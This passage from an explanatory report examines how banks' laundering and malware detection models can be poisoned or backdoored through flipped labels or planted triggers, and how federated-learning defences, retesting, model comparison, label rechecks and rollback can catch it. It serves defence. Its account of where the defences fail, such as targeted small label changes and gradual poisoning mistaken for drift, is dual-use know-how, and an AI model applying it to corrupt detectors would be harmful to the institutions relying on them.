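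GShield assumes nobody attacks during the opening rounds, so a dishonest bank that joined at the start would help define what counts as normal. The results are also uneven. On the first data set, extending the opening period to 15 rounds should have helped, but recognition of the targeted class fell from 77% to 62%.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against participants who flip labels when training a shared model. Each participant reports how often the model agrees with its labels in each class. The server calculates the agreement expected from that participant's mix of classes and treats those that fall short as suspect. It also compares the direction of each participant's update with the others'. In a test on photographs with 20 participants, eight of whom flipped all their labels, accuracy was 72% with the defence and 44% without it. The server identified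 all eight and excluded nobody else. A rival method that gave the server 100 trusted examples reached 69%.

Participants can lie in their reports. The check on updates still exposed the liars when participants' data differed moderately. When the data differed greatly, the server found only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs, and accuracy was no better than without a defence. A few participants then held most of each class, so the attackers' own reports largely set the standard for checking their updates. Banks' data may well differ this much, since a bank that serves importers sees quite different laundering from one that serves pensioners.

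The correction for differences in participants' data was still necessary. Without it, a server that filtered out participants with low agreement excluded an average of 18 out of 20 when all were honest.

Neither defence has been tested against the attack that would matter most to a launderer, in which a bank changes only the handful of labels needed to protect one gang. Both studies tested participants who flipped whole classes or large shares of their labels. The smallest share that Rahman and colleagues tested was a quarter of each attacker's labels, and they did not test backdoors.

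### Checks after training

Every retraining can introduce new poisoned data, so the NSA guidance calls for revalidating the model whenever it receives new data or user feedback. The test set must come from a source the attacker cannot reach, and testers need to report results separately for each laundering pattern or malware family, as in the retesting by Shapira and colleagues.

Such a test needs enough cases of each pattern. Suppose a clean detector catches 80% of gather-scatter payments and a poisoned one catches 40%. With five trusted cases, the poisoned detector would typically catch two, but a clean one would catch two or fewer about one time in 17 by chance. An agency that tested 100 patterns this way would get about six false warnings at every retraining. With 20 cases, the poisoned detector would typically catch eight, and a clean one would catch eight or fewer only about one time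 in 10,000. A trusted test set can therefore be much smaller than a trusted training set. Banks could fill gaps in their test sets with simulated laundering, whose labels are certain. A test set will reveal a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger.

Staff can also run the new model and the previous one on the same recent cases and examine those that only the old model flags. In the earlier example of 10 million payments, poisoning made the detector stop flagging 40 of one gang's payments. That change is too small to notice in the totals, but it would stand out in a list of dropped alerts sorted by account. Retraining on clean data also changes many scores, so the list could be long. The comparison fails if both versions are poisoned or if the attacker has not yet used the trigger.

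Gradual poisoning is harder to detect this way, though comparing each new model with one from a year ago as well as last month's would help. According to the guidance, slow changes in performance are more likely to come from natural drift, and abrupt changes from an attack. Staff who followed this rule would mistake gradual poisoning for drift and see no sign of a backdoor.

Hand-written rules are a useful check on a model because poisoned training data cannot change them. A bank might send every payment of a certain type to an investigator, whatever score the model gives it. Criminals who learn a rule can avoid triggering it, as they did by keeping cash deposits just below the reporting threshold, so rules work best alongside a model.

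Human reviewers can recheck labels before training. Suppose a bank has a second investigator reopen a random 5% of closed alerts. If the corrupt investigator wrongly closed four alerts, as in the earlier example, the second investigator would have only a 19% chance of seeing any of them. With 40 wrongly closed alerts, the chance would be 87%. Rechecking more of the alerts close to the threshold, where a few false labels matter most, would improve the odds. Reviewers are less help against clean-label attacks. According to the guidance, they can similarly miss subtle edits to web data that still affect a model.

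Rollback depends on records that staff made before the attack. A ledger of signed changes would let them rebuild the training data as it stood on any date, although, according to the guidance, they may have to delete old material that is no longer relevant. An agency could test rollback with a drill in which one team adds marked examples to a copy of the training data and another finds when they were added, removes them and retrains the model. The agency would measure how long this took and how many marked examples remained. Whether any agency has run such a drill is unconfirmed.
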